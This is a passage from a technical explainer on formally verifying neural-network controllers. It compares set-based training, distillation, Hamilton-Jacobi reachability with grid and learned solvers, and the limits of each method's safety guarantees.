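CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the standard controller satisfies the specification, so JuliaReach's failure is due to conservatism. CORA was about 180 times as fast on the set-trained network, largely because only the standard network needed recursive splitting. CROWN-Reach needed about 26 times fewer pieces but was only six times as fast. It analyses pieces in parallel, so a small number may leave much of the hardware idle.

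This comparison covers only one pair of networks on one task. The two controllers may also steer the robot along different paths, and a path that stays further from the obstacle is easier to verify even with equally loose bounds. The competition results don't separate the effect of the path from the effect of tighter bounds.

### Fitting a controller to one verifier

CORA's developers invented set-based training, and they train with the same kind of zonotopes that CORA uses for verification. Perhaps the training merely finds weights that suit zonotopes. CORA's much larger speed-up on the navigation task is consistent with this, though differences in how the tools split and parallelise could also contribute.

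Wendl and colleagues answer the objection with a similar navigation experiment on their own networks. All four tools they tested verified the set-trained controller, but only CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the standard one. They describe the three tools besides CORA as methods that do not rely on zonotopes, but JuliaReach does use zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach and NNV provide better evidence. CROWN-Reach took 130 seconds on the standard controller and 21 on the set-trained one. NNV, which uses star sets, verified only the set-trained controller, in 32 minutes.

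The image experiments also partly support the reply. Networks trained with plain interval bounds passed the zonotope check on 95.6 per cent of the handwritten digits, almost as many as those trained with zonotopes. But on photographs of house numbers, networks trained with intervals over smaller neighbourhoods passed the check on only 12.6 per cent, which Koller and colleagues take as a sign that these networks need a stronger verifier.

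A poor match between training and verifier can result in fewer proofs, but it cannot make a sound verifier prove something false, because the verifier analyses the finished network from scratch. An error in the verifier's code that makes the computed sets too small is more worrying, because training with the same code will favour weights that trigger the error. Checking the finished controller with an independent tool reduces this risk.

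### What tighter bounds cost

The loss of accuracy is clearest for images. On small colour photographs, accuracy was 83.0 per cent with adversarial training and 63.9 per cent with set-based training, and the quick check proved 37.8 per cent of the images robust. On a harder set with more classes, accuracy fell from 28.1 per cent with adversarial training to 16.7 per cent with set-based training, and the check proved almost none of the images robust. Tighter bounds during training can reduce the loss. On the digits, replacing intervals with zonotopes in set-based training raised accuracy from 97.8 to 98.6 per cent and also increased the share of digits proved robust.

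Wendl and colleagues report that controllers trained with the simpler penalty can do worse than conventionally trained ones when perturbations are small or absent. Their set-trained quadrotor, for example, moves more slowly and reaches its target altitude later. But their set-trained hopping robot had better worst-case runs than a standard one even without noise. In the navigation benchmark, both controllers reach the goal, but the competition does not compare their rewards.

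The slower quadrotor may reflect a conflict in the training objective, since correcting an error requires the action to change with the state. Take the plant $dx/dt = u$ with the continuous controller $u = -kx$. Over a range of states of width $w$, the actions have a range of width $kw$, so a penalty on the action set favours a small $k$. But if the states start with a spread of $w_0$, their spread at time $t$ is

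$$w_0\, e^{-kt},$$

so a large $k$ gives the smaller reachable set. With $k = 0$ the action set is a single point and the reachable set never shrinks.

With sensor noise, a smaller $k$ gives tighter bounds instead. If the start is known exactly and each reading may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the width at time $t$ is $2\varepsilon(1 - e^{-kt})$, which grows with $k$. The navigation experiment by Wendl and colleagues fits this case, since it has one starting state and noise at every reading. The competition's version has a range of starts and no sensor noise, but the set-trained controller was still easier to verify.

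### Differentiating through the closed loop

Training can avoid this conflict by penalising the reachable set itself. immrax makes this possible because it uses JAX, a library that computes derivatives automatically. A loss can include the limits of the reachable set at a later time, and its gradient then passes through both the plant and the network. In the example without noise, the derivative of the final width with respect to $k$ is $-t\,w_0\,e^{-kt}$. This is negative, so gradient steps that reduce the width increase $k$.

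Sasaki and colleagues describe this as a way to train networks with robustness guarantees in the closed loop. Harapanahalli and Coogan, who developed immrax, pursue such guarantees for invariant sets with flat sides in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024). *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) also trains controllers together with a proof that the state stays in a chosen set, and *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies set-based training to the proof itself. The last three methods are meant to give guarantees without a time limit.

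The competition tested immrax on the network trained with CORA's method, so that result does not show how much closed-loop training helps. Long horizons are likely to be difficult because relaxation errors compound from step to step in a closed loop, and Koller and colleagues note that large relaxation errors during training lead to poor performance.

### Distilling the policy first

If retraining the original controller isn't practical, engineers can train a simpler one to imitate it, a method called *distillation*. Several of the competition's networks imitate other controllers. The unicycle's network, for instance, learned from a controller that plans ahead with a model of the car.

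The imitator can be a smaller network or a decision tree, which compares state variables with thresholds and outputs a fixed action at each endpoint, or *leaf*. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama trained decision trees to imitate neural-network policies. They proved that one tree never loses a toy version of the game Pong and that another keeps a cart-pole stable. Each tree performed as well as the network it imitated.

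A decision-tree controller is easy to bound because its action is constant within each leaf. The tool splits the set of states at the tree's thresholds, so the controller adds no relaxation error. But a set that crosses thresholds at every step can split into more and more pieces, and a constant action cannot bring nearby states closer together.

A tree that closely imitates a network can also behave differently from it in the loop. Suppose a tree replaces the running example's network and outputs $0.25$ for states below $-0.5$, $0.75$ for states from $-0.5$ up to $0$, and $1$ for states from $0$ up. On $[-1, 1]$ its action differs from the network's by at most $0.25$. The state $-1$ stays where it is under the network, but under the tree it falls by $0.125$ at every step and reaches $-2$ after eight steps. A tool can compute this drift exactly, so the engineer would discover the fault, but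 the tree would need retraining.

A proof for the imitator applies to the original only if the two are provably close. If their actions differ by at most $\delta$ in every relevant state, the analyst can treat the difference as a disturbance of size $\delta$ and verify the imitator under that disturbance. But proving that limit requires bounding the original network, which distillation was meant to avoid, so it is simpler to deploy the imitator itself. A smaller network is not necessarily easier to verify, as the 275-parameter network in VNN-COMP showed.

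## What does Hamilton-Jacobi reachability compute, and how does it apply to a learned controller?

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the plant alone and computes what the best possible controller could achieve. It assigns each state a number, called the *value*, rather than propagating a set of states forward. The value measures how close to failure the system must come from that state, even under the best controller. The states whose value is zero or less form the backward reachable tube. The same calculation can test a particular network if that network replaces the best controller.

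### The value of a state

The calculation needs a function $l(x)$ that is zero or negative in the failure set and positive elsewhere, usually the distance to the failure set. The smallest $l$ along a run shows how close the run came to failure, and the run fails exactly when this number is zero or less. The value $V(x,t)$ is the smallest $l$ between time $t$ and a final time $T$ when the control keeps it as high as possible and the disturbance pushes it as low as possible:

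$$V(x,t) = \max_{u(\cdot)}\, \min_{d(\cdot)}\, \min_{s \in [t,T]} l(x(s)).$$

The disturbance has a small advantage in this game because at each instant it may depend on the action the controller has just chosen, though not on later ones. Real wind does not react to a pilot, but Bansal and colleagues explain that the game allows this because one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for whatever the controller does.

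Take a vehicle $p$ metres from a wall and moving towards it at speed $v$. Its controller chooses a braking rate $u$ between 0 and 1 m/s², and the brakes hold the vehicle once it has stopped:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -u + d, \qquad l = p.$$

Without a disturbance, full braking stops the vehicle after $v^2/2$ metres, so $V = p - v^2/2$ if the time horizon is long enough for it to stop. At 3 m and 2 m/s, the vehicle stops after 2 m and the value is 1. If a slope can reduce the braking by up to 0.2 m/s², the net braking may be only 0.8 m/s². The vehicle then needs 2.5 m to stop, and the value falls to 0.5.

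The value also depends on how much time remains. With one second left and no disturbance, the vehicle covers 1.5 m and the value is 1.5. With two or more seconds left, the value is 1 because the vehicle stops within two seconds. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the value settles in this way for many systems as the horizon grows.

Suppose a learned controller brakes at only 0.5 m/s². It needs 4 m to stop and hits the wall, even though its starting state has a positive value.

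### The equation behind it

The equation for $V$ comes from *dynamic programming*, which relates the value now to the value a moment later. Over a short time $\delta$, the closest approach to failure either happens now or lies ahead:

$$V(x,t) \approx \min\Bigl\{\, l(x),\ \max_u \min_d V\bigl(x + \delta f(x,u,d),\, t+\delta\bigr) \Bigr\}.$$

For small $\delta$, the value a moment later is about $V + \delta\,(V_t + \nabla V \cdot f)$, where $V_t$ is the rate of change of $V$ with time and $\nabla V$ is its gradient with respect to the state. The controls and disturbances affect only the last term, and its best-against-worst outcome is the *Hamiltonian*:

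$$H(x, \nabla V) = \max_u \min_d\ \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d).$$

If $V < l$, the closest approach lies ahead, so the second option in the minimum equals $V$. This requires $V_t + H = 0$. If $V = l$, the closest approach is now and the second option cannot be smaller than $V$, so $V_t + H \ge 0$. One line covers both cases:

$$\min\{\, V_t + H,\ l - V \,\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x).$$

The condition at $T$ holds because no time remains to get closer. The whole line is a *variational inequality*, and solvers work backward from $T$.

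The braking example satisfies it. The gradient of $p - v^2/2$ is $(1, -v)$, so without a disturbance

$$\nabla V \cdot f = -v + vu = -v(1-u).$$

This is largest at full braking, where it equals zero. $V_t$ is also zero once the value has settled, and $l - V = v^2/2$ is never negative. Under gentler braking, the value falls at the rate $v(1-u)$.

The derivation assumes that $V$ has a gradient, but $V$ may have creases, where it has none. For example, if a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, $V$ has a crease between the two choices. A *viscosity solution* is a kind of solution that allows creases and still singles out the right function. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) prove under mild assumptions that $V$ is the only continuous viscosity solution. They also prove that if $V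 > 0$, some control avoids failure against every disturbance strategy, and if $V < 0$, some disturbance strategy forces failure whatever the control.

It is less clear whether states with a value of exactly zero are safe. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) corrects a standard theorem, which says that the states with $V \le 0$ are exactly the unsafe ones. The theorem also requires that the failure set include its own boundary and that, for each state and control, the velocities the disturbance can produce form a convex set.

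In their counterexample to the standard theorem, a system drifts steadily towards a single forbidden point, with sideways velocity $a + b$. The control $a$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$, but the disturbance $b$ must be exactly $-1$ or $1$. By switching quickly, the disturbance can cancel the control on average and bring the system arbitrarily close to the point, so the value is zero. But it cannot keep the sideways displacement at exactly zero, and once there is any displacement, the controller can push in the same direction and prevent a return, so the system never hits the point. Calling such states unsafe is merely cautious, but in problems about reaching a goal, the corresponding mistake is to guarantee success where the disturbance can prevent it. Hirsch and McEneaney's group do not consider either issue an immediate concern for practitioners, and numerical error makes the computed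 zero level inexact anyway.

### Using the value as a safety filter

The value also gives a controller. In each state, the *optimal safety action* is the $u$ that attains the maximum in the Hamiltonian, which is full braking in the braking example. A *safety filter* applies the learned controller's action while $V$ is well above zero and switches to the optimal safety action when $V$ gets close to zero.

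Suppose the vehicle starts 3 m from the wall at 2 m/s with the weak learned controller. The value falls by half a metre for every metre travelled and reaches zero 1 m from the wall, at a speed of 1.41 m/s. Full braking from there takes exactly 1 m, so the vehicle would just touch the wall. A filter that takes over at $V = 0.1$ stops the vehicle 0.1 m short of the wall. The value is falling by about 0.7 m per second when it reaches this threshold, so if the filter checks only ten times a second, the value can fall another 0.07 m before the filter acts.

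The filter doesn't require the network's weights, because its guarantee applies to the network and filter together. That guarantee holds only if the system starts outside the tube and both the model and the computed $V$ are accurate enough near the boundary.

Wang and colleagues point out that switching interferes as little as possible in principle, but can change the control rapidly and erratically if the learned controller keeps driving the system back to the boundary. Filters based on *control barrier functions*, another kind of function for proving safety, instead solve a small optimisation problem at every cycle to find the action closest to the network's proposal that still meets a safety condition. This gives smoother corrections.

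Either kind of filter corrects the controller without considering the task. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, therefore include the value function $V$ in the planning. Their controller repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead, and every plan must end in a state where $V$ is at least a small positive number. They prove that a valid next plan always exists if $V$ is exact and the system starts in a safe state. For their robot arm, which has 14 state variables, they approximate $V$ with a neural network, so the proof's exactness condition does not hold.

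### Solving the equation on a grid

Few systems have a formula for $V$, so solvers usually store its values on a grid. The solver sets $V$ equal to $l$ at every grid point at time $T$, then steps backward in time. At each step it estimates the gradient at each point from neighbouring values, computes the Hamiltonian and updates $V$. It then keeps the lower of the old and new values, so that a failure at any time within the horizon counts.

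A grid can represent a tube of any shape, including one with holes or several separate parts, so the solver doesn't have to enclose the set in a box or zonotope. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem researchers call the *curse of dimensionality*. With 100 points per dimension, three variables need $10^6$ values, or 4 megabytes at four bytes each. Six variables need $10^{12}$ values, or 4 terabytes. The competition's quadrotor, with 12 variables, would need $10^{24}$ values. Finer grids also need shorter time steps, so halving the spacing with $n$ variables multiplies the computation by about $2^{n+1}$.

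Faster hardware and code help, but mainly in low dimensions. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, report these times for two pursuit problems on one workstation graphics processor:

| State variables | Points per dimension | Total points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 133,000 | 9 ms |
| 3 | 101 | 1.03 million | 102 ms |
| 4 | 31 | 924,000 | 16 ms |
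| 4 | 51 | 6.8 million | 222 ms |

Earlier methods typically took minutes to hours to compute a tube in advance, then looked up values during operation. At these speeds, a robot could recompute the tube whenever its estimate of the wind or the road's grip changed. Weekly and Bayen write that the computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions and that "we only move the constants". At the same speed per point, a grid with 51 points per dimension would take at least 11 seconds with five variables and nearly ten minutes with six. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues write that grids are usually limited to fewer than six dimensions.

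Weekly and Bayen propose their solver as a safety layer beneath learned policies, including models that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot actions. They have not yet tested it in that role. They demonstrate it on six simulated quadcopters, where the solver computes which one can reach each part of a region first in shifting wind.

### Are grid solutions sound?

The states with $V \le 0$ are the exact tube, apart from the caveat about $V = 0$, but a grid solver only approximates $V$. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) points out that such solvers generally do not account for the error from the grid. Their results become exact as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, so the method is convergent in the terminology used for set propagation. It is not sound, because on any actual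 grid the computed tube may be too large in some places and too small in others.

A classical theorem by Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions bounds the error for *monotone* schemes, in which raising any stored value never lowers an updated one. The bound shrinks with the square root of the time step. But monotone schemes are at most first-order accurate, so the theorem does not cover the fifth-order scheme that Weekly and Bayen use. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) notes that high-order schemes also lose accuracy at creases in the value function.

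In practice the errors can be small. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) describes a test on a two-dimensional problem with a known exact answer. On grids from 51 to 301 points per dimension, the computed boundary was off by about a tenth of the grid spacing on average and about half at most. This suggests a margin of at least one grid cell, though one example can't establish a general rule.

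Weekly and Bayen also found that numerical settings can matter more than this. With default settings, their tube for a four-variable pursuit problem was 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller than the one from the standard library hj_reachability, because the two programs treat the edge of the grid differently and apply different amounts of artificial smoothing. With matching settings, they agreed to within 0.6 per cent. This shows that both programs implement the same scheme correctly, but not how accurate the scheme is. A tube that is too small is more dangerous for a safety filter than one that is too large.

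Tabbara and colleagues developed a sound alternative for plants that move in discrete steps. For each grid cell and action, their method follows the centre of the cell for one step and draws a box around the result, large enough to contain the successors of all other states in the cell. It then assumes that the system may end up in any cell the box touches. Applying this rule repeatedly gives a lower bound on the value everywhere in each cell, and hence an over-approximation of the unsafe set on a grid of any fineness. If the plant has finitely many possible actions, the method also gives an upper bound, and it splits cells that the two bounds leave undecided. The method does not remove the curse of dimensionality, and the largest of its five test systems has five state variables.

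### Splitting the state into smaller systems

Some plants separate into parts that a solver can handle one at a time. Suppose a vehicle moves independently in two directions, with its own control and disturbance in each, and must be outside a rectangular zone at a given moment. The disturbances can force the vehicle into the zone only if they can force it into the zone's range in both directions. The solver can therefore compute an unsafe set for each direction and intersect the two, with no loss of precision.

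The same intersection is too large for a tube, which covers failure at any time. It includes states from which the vehicle must enter one range at two seconds and the other at four, without ever being in both at the same time.

Bansal and colleagues describe a more general technique in which the parts may share states, controls and disturbances. It gives exact results for some systems, and researchers have applied it to quadrotor models with six and ten state variables. If a ten-variable system splits into two four-variable parts and one two-variable part, grids with 100 points per dimension need about $2 \times 10^8$ points in total instead of $10^{20}$.

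When the parts do not separate cleanly, the analyst can treat a variable from one part as a disturbance in another. The result errs only toward calling safe states unsafe, but it can be very conservative. In the braking example, one could drop the speed from the state and assume only that it stays between 0 and 2 m/s. The vehicle could then travel 4 m in two seconds, so the analysis would call the starting point at 3 m unsafe because it no longer accounts for braking reducing the speed. For linear plants, a formula can also give the value at a single state without a grid. Neural networks can approximate $V$ in even higher dimensions, but it is then harder to justify calling the result a guarantee.

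### Verifying a fixed controller

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, adapt the method to controllers that already exist and that see the state imperfectly. The standard formulation cannot handle imperfect perception directly, because it lets the best controller choose its action from the true state. But a fixed controller has no choice to make. Their framework, RoVer-CoRe, substitutes the controller into the plant and treats the perception error $e$ as a second adversary beside the disturbance. If the controller $\pi$ receives the estimate $x + e$, the Hamiltonian becomes

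$$H = \min_{d,\,e}\ \nabla V \cdot f\bigl(x,\, \pi(x+e),\, d\bigr).$$

Fixing the controller removes the maximum over controls, so the tube contains the states from which that controller can fail. In the braking example with perfect perception, fixing $u = 0.5$ gives the value $p - v^2$. At 3 m and 2 m/s this value is $-1$, compared with $+1$ for the best controller.

If the controller is a network, finding the worst error exactly may be too hard. RoVer-CoRe then uses a verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN to find a box $U(x)$ that contains every action the network could choose at $x$ under any allowed error:

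$$H \;\ge\; \min_{d,\; u \in U(x)}\ \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d).$$

A lower Hamiltonian makes the value fall faster as the solver steps backward. The computed value is therefore, if anything, too low, which makes the tube too large and errs on the side of safety.

RoVer-CoRe bounds the network's output separately at each grid point, using only the readings that are possible at that point. This avoids much of the looseness that forward methods introduce where the network's output feeds into the plant. With perfect perception, the tool could instead run the network once per point.

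Lin and colleagues call the result conservative but sound, which is true of the exact solution to their modified equation. The grid solver, however, adds the unbounded error that Tabbara and colleagues describe, and it uses the network's bounds only at the grid points. The analysis also assumes continuous rather than sample-and-hold control.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

In the first case study, an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from a wing-mounted camera, and a simple formula steers from these estimates:

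$$u = \tan(a\,\hat p_x + b\,\hat\theta), \qquad a = -0.013, \quad b = -0.44.$$

The aircraft fails if it gets 10 m from the centreline. Lin and colleagues measured the camera network's errors on test images from a flight simulator and chose limits that cover a given share of them, rather than verifying the network itself. They leave the alternative of modelling the images too, for instance with a generative network, to future work. Because the tangent increases with its argument here, the worst error is always at one of the chosen limits, and the Hamiltonian needs no approximation.

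Each tube took at most two seconds to compute on a grid with 101 points in each of three dimensions. An aircraft starting on the centreline was safe for the full 20 seconds when the error limits covered up to 99.68 per cent of the test errors, but unsafe when they covered 99.7 per cent.

This coverage is not the probability that a run is safe. With one image per second and independent errors, at least 6 per cent of 20-second runs would include an error outside the limits, and the proof would not apply to them. But the analysis allows for the error staying at its worst throughout a run, so one larger error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway. The example also needed only two state variables, because distance along the runway affects neither the steering nor the failure set.

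Lin and colleagues repeated the calculation for many values of $a$ and $b$ and found controllers that remained safe at 99.7 per cent coverage. A controller that responds too strongly to sideways position overcorrects a misjudged position and leaves the runway. If it responds too strongly to heading, a heading error can make the aircraft appear aligned with the centreline while it drifts away.

### A rover in the dark

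The second study, inspired by a NASA concept for driving on the Moon at night, has a rover avoid obstacles while driving at 1 m/s. With its headlights off, the rover's position estimate may drift by another 0.1 m in each coordinate every second, and its heading estimate by another 0.02 radians. Switching on the headlights resets these errors to zero but uses energy.

Lin and colleagues compared an expert controller, stored as a table of actions, with a network trained to imitate it. They used alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the network's output at each point of a grid with 100 points for each of the three state variables and for time. Computing these $10^8$ bounds took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and solving for the value took about 20 seconds more. The network's tubes were consistently larger than the expert's because of both imperfect imitation and loose bounds, but the study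 does not show how much each contributes.

They also searched for the expert controller's unsafe states by simulation, with 10,000 runs from every grid state under random perception errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe identified, because random errors tend to cancel over a run, whereas worst-case errors keep pushing the system in the harmful direction. The simulation estimates stopped changing after a tenth of the runs, which wrongly suggested that they were complete. For the expert controller, RoVer-CoRe also produced error sequences that led to collisions. It cannot always do so for the network, because the box $U(x)$ may contain actions that the network never takes.

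The value function also determines when to switch on the lights. With its lights on, the rover is safe if it is outside the tube for perfect perception, so Lin and colleagues used that tube as the failure set and computed how long the rover could drive in the dark before growing errors might push it in. With the resulting rule, the rover stayed safe when it started from points that had previously led to collisions. The rule switched the lights on slightly earlier for the network than for the expert.

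### Comparison with a set-based tool

Lin and colleagues compared the conservatism of RoVer-CoRe and NNV 2.0 by running both on the same network, with one round obstacle and fixed limits on the perception error. They ran NNV backward in time from the obstacle. The table gives the volume of each computed tube, in square metres times radians.

| Horizon | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
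| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while RoVer-CoRe took 17 seconds to bound the network and 10 seconds to solve the equation on a graphics processor. Lin and colleagues attribute the growing gap to wrapping, because NNV enclosed its set in a new box at every step. In a tighter mode without these boxes, NNV's tube was still 2.04 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's at one second, and after that the number of pieces became unmanageable.

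In three dimensions, a ratio of 3.17 corresponds to sides about 47 per cent longer on average. RoVer-CoRe's own developers ran the comparison, which covers one network and one rival tool, and they did not test CORA or CROWN-Reach on the whole closed loop. The comparison is also between a method designed to enclose every reachable state and a grid approximation that may miss some. Grid error alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference, because the obstacle is 10 to 20 grid cells across. The problem has three state variables, which is the size that suits a grid best, and a grid would be infeasible with a dozen.

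## Is a Hamilton-Jacobi value function learned by a neural network still a guarantee?

A neural network can store a value function without a grid, so memory need not grow exponentially with the number of state variables. But the trained network only approximates the true value function, and where it overestimates the value, it may label a state safe even though the system will crash from there. A learned value function therefore provides a guarantee only once someone bounds its error, and how strong that guarantee is depends on whether the bound comes from sampled tests or from a proof.

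### Training on the equation

Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published DeepReach in 2021. Its network takes a state and a time and outputs a value $V_\theta(x,t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Nobody has to supply correct values for it to imitate, because the training loss comes from the equation itself. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* writes that equation as

$$V_t + \min\{0,\ H(x, \nabla V)\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x),$$

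which has the same solution as the variational inequality given earlier. Training draws random states and times and penalises two errors. One is the gap between $V_\theta$ and $l$ at the final time $T$. The other is the *residual*, the amount by which the left-hand side of the equation differs from zero when $V_\theta$ replaces $V$. The residual depends on the network's gradient, and a ReLU network's gradient jumps at every bend, so DeepReach uses sine functions as activations instead.

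The true value at any moment depends on the values after it, so training follows a *time curriculum*, fitting the final time first and then gradually extending the horizon backward. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, point out that the computation needed for training depends on the complexity of the value function, whereas the computation needed for a grid depends on its resolution. They use DeepReach for three cars that must avoid one another, a problem with nine state variables, too many for a grid.

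### Learning with a discount

Reinforcement learning offers another way past the grid, and it can work with a simulator instead of equations. For a plant that moves in steps, with no time limit and no disturbance, the safety value satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\bigl\{\, l(x),\ \max_u V(x') \,\bigr\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state under the action $u$. A learning algorithm guesses $V$, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as its next guess. The trouble is that many functions satisfy this equation. Any constant below the lowest value of $l$ does, for example, so an algorithm that starts from such a constant never leaves it.

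Jaime Fisac and colleagues (2019) solved this problem with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma \min\bigl\{\, l(x),\ \max_u V(x') \,\bigr\}.$$

Each update now multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most $\gamma$. This makes the update a *contraction*, so repeating it leads to the same answer from every starting guess.

That answer differs from the original value. The minimum on the right never exceeds $l$, so mixing in some of $l$ never lowers the result, and the discounted value is never below the true one. The unsafe set recovered from it can therefore be too small, leaving some unsafe states labelled safe. Suppose a vehicle without brakes rolls towards a wall at 1 m per step and stops 1 m inside it, where $l = -1$. The true value is $-1$ at every distance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted value is $-0.10$ at 3 m but $+0.31$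 at 4 m, so from 4 m away the vehicle counts as safe although it is certain to crash. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the false label begins at 13 m, but learning is slower. Guaranteeing that an initial error has shrunk to 1 per cent takes 459 updates instead of 44.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, remove this distortion by building on a value function in which the discount multiplies the distance itself. A margin $l$ that occurs $s$ seconds ahead counts as $e^{-\lambda s} l$, where $\lambda$ is the discount rate. The factor is positive, so it never changes a sign. In discrete steps, and for avoiding failure, the update becomes

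$$V(x) = \min\bigl\{\, l(x),\ \gamma \max_u V(x') \,\bigr\}.$$

El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their update is a contraction and that its only solution is negative for exactly the states that enter the set in question. They prove this for reaching a target and state that the avoidance case is analogous. For the rolling vehicle at $n$ metres, the new value is $-0.9^{\,n+1}$, which is negative at every distance.

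The value is also very small when the crash is far away. At 50 m it is about $-0.005$, so a network with an error of 0.01 could give the wrong sign. With no time limit, a state that remains safe forever has a value of exactly zero, because the discount shrinks every margin toward zero over time. A network cannot reliably distinguish zero from a slightly negative value. A finite horizon avoids this problem. In numerical experiments, El-Hajj and colleagues found that the boundary of the learned set lined up with the Hamilton-Jacobi solution.

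Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, get a contraction without any discount. They divide the horizon into time slices and train one network per slice, working backward. The value in the current slice satisfies

$$V(x,t) = \min\Bigl\{\, l(x),\ (1-\beta)\,V(x, t+\Delta) + \beta \max_u V(x_u, t) \Bigr\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the time between slices and $x_u$ is the state a short step ahead under the action $u$. The slice at $t + \Delta$ is already finished, so it acts as an anchor, and each update multiplies differences between guesses for the current slice by at most $\beta$. If the two steps are equally long, $\beta = 1/2$. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this scheme approaches the true value as both steps shrink to zero. The proof does not say how closely a trained network matches the exact solution.

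### What the solvers of 2026 were accurate against

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two routes. Its solver also works backward in time, finishing each window before starting the one that precedes it. It applies to plants whose motion depends linearly on the control and the disturbance. In continuous time, the optimal action for such a plant lies at an extreme of its range, such as full braking or none. The solver therefore simulates one step with each control at its upper and then its lower limit, checks which next state has the higher learned value, and trains a second network to choose that limit. It does the same for disturbances, but looks for the lower value. The solver doesn't need the gradient of the value, but it does not converge to the exact optimum because the best action in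 discrete time may lie between the limits.

The reference for "accurate" changed from test to test:

| System (state variables) | Solver | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher-subscriber network (80) | gradient-free | exact solution | 2.1% of the states that cannot reach the target labelled as able to |
| Quadrotor and gate (13) | gradient-free | runs under its own controller | 3.73% of states labelled safe, 3.65% passed a sampling test |
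| Vertical drone | Contract2Reach | runs under its own controller, grid solution for the boundary | 0.06% of the states labelled safe failed |
| Quadrotor (13) | Contract2Reach | runs under its own controller | 0.24% of the states labelled safe failed |
| Publisher-subscriber network (40) | Contract2Reach | runs under its own controller, near-exact solution for the boundary | 3.04% of the states labelled safe failed |

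Only the 80-variable test in this table compares the whole learned set with the true one. It is also the least typical problem, because one uncontrolled publisher influences 79 subscribers and the equations separate into small parts, which makes an exact solution possible. Success on this test does not show that the solver would do as well on 80 variables that all affect one another.

Runs under the solver's own controller test only whether the value function and the controller agree. If the learned controller fails from a state that a better one could save, the test counts that state as unsafe, and a value function that wrongly labels it unsafe looks accurate. The quadrotor's controller succeeded from 4.8 per cent of random starts. Feng and colleagues attribute the low rate to starts from which gravity makes failure unavoidable under any controller, and cite as support two planning methods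 that succeeded from only 0.3 and 2.1 per cent. Without a reference solution, nobody knows how many of the failed starts a better controller could have saved.

Percentages of the state space also obscure errors at the boundary. On the 40-variable network, only 0.25 per cent of the states labelled safe by a version of DeepReach that also trains on planned runs failed, so it scored better on this measure than Contract2Reach. Lee and colleagues also compared the predicted boundary with the reference on 100 two-dimensional slices. The DeepReach version produced the wrong number of boundary curves on 72 slices, compared with 27 for Contract2Reach. On some slices, the DeepReach version put every state in one class. Such slices occupy almost none of a 40-dimensional space, so these mistakes barely affect the percentages.

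Feng and colleagues also trained a safety value for model racing cars in simulation. Its input is an overhead image of the track, 128 by 128 pixels, together with the car's speed and a few other measurements, more than 16,000 numbers in all. The car itself has only a handful of state variables, and the image describes the track around it. With the learned value as a safety filter, the car had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds, on either familiar or unfamiliar tracks. Without the filter, a deliberately poor controller crashed in about half of the trials. A physical car then completed ten laps of a new track without a collision, at up to 1.5 m/s, with a motion-capture system supplying its position. The unfiltered controller hit something three times in its first lap. These are good test results for a filter, but they don't prove that it will always prevent collisions. After 50 trials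 without a collision, the true collision rate could still be nearly 6 per cent per trial, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Why a small residual is not a bound

Training measures the residual only at sampled points, and a function can be badly wrong while its residual is zero at nearly all of them. Take a horizon of one second and a function that equals $l$ at the final time, rises to the constant 1 within the last 0.0001 seconds, and has that value at all earlier times. It meets the final condition exactly. A constant has no slope in time or space, so the residual in the form above is zero everywhere outside the short transition. A batch of 1,000 random times misses the transition nine times out of ten and reports a perfect fit, yet the function labels every state safe. (The earlier form of the equation would reject this function wherever its value exceeds $l$. But it would accept a constant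 below every value of $l$, which labels every state unsafe.)

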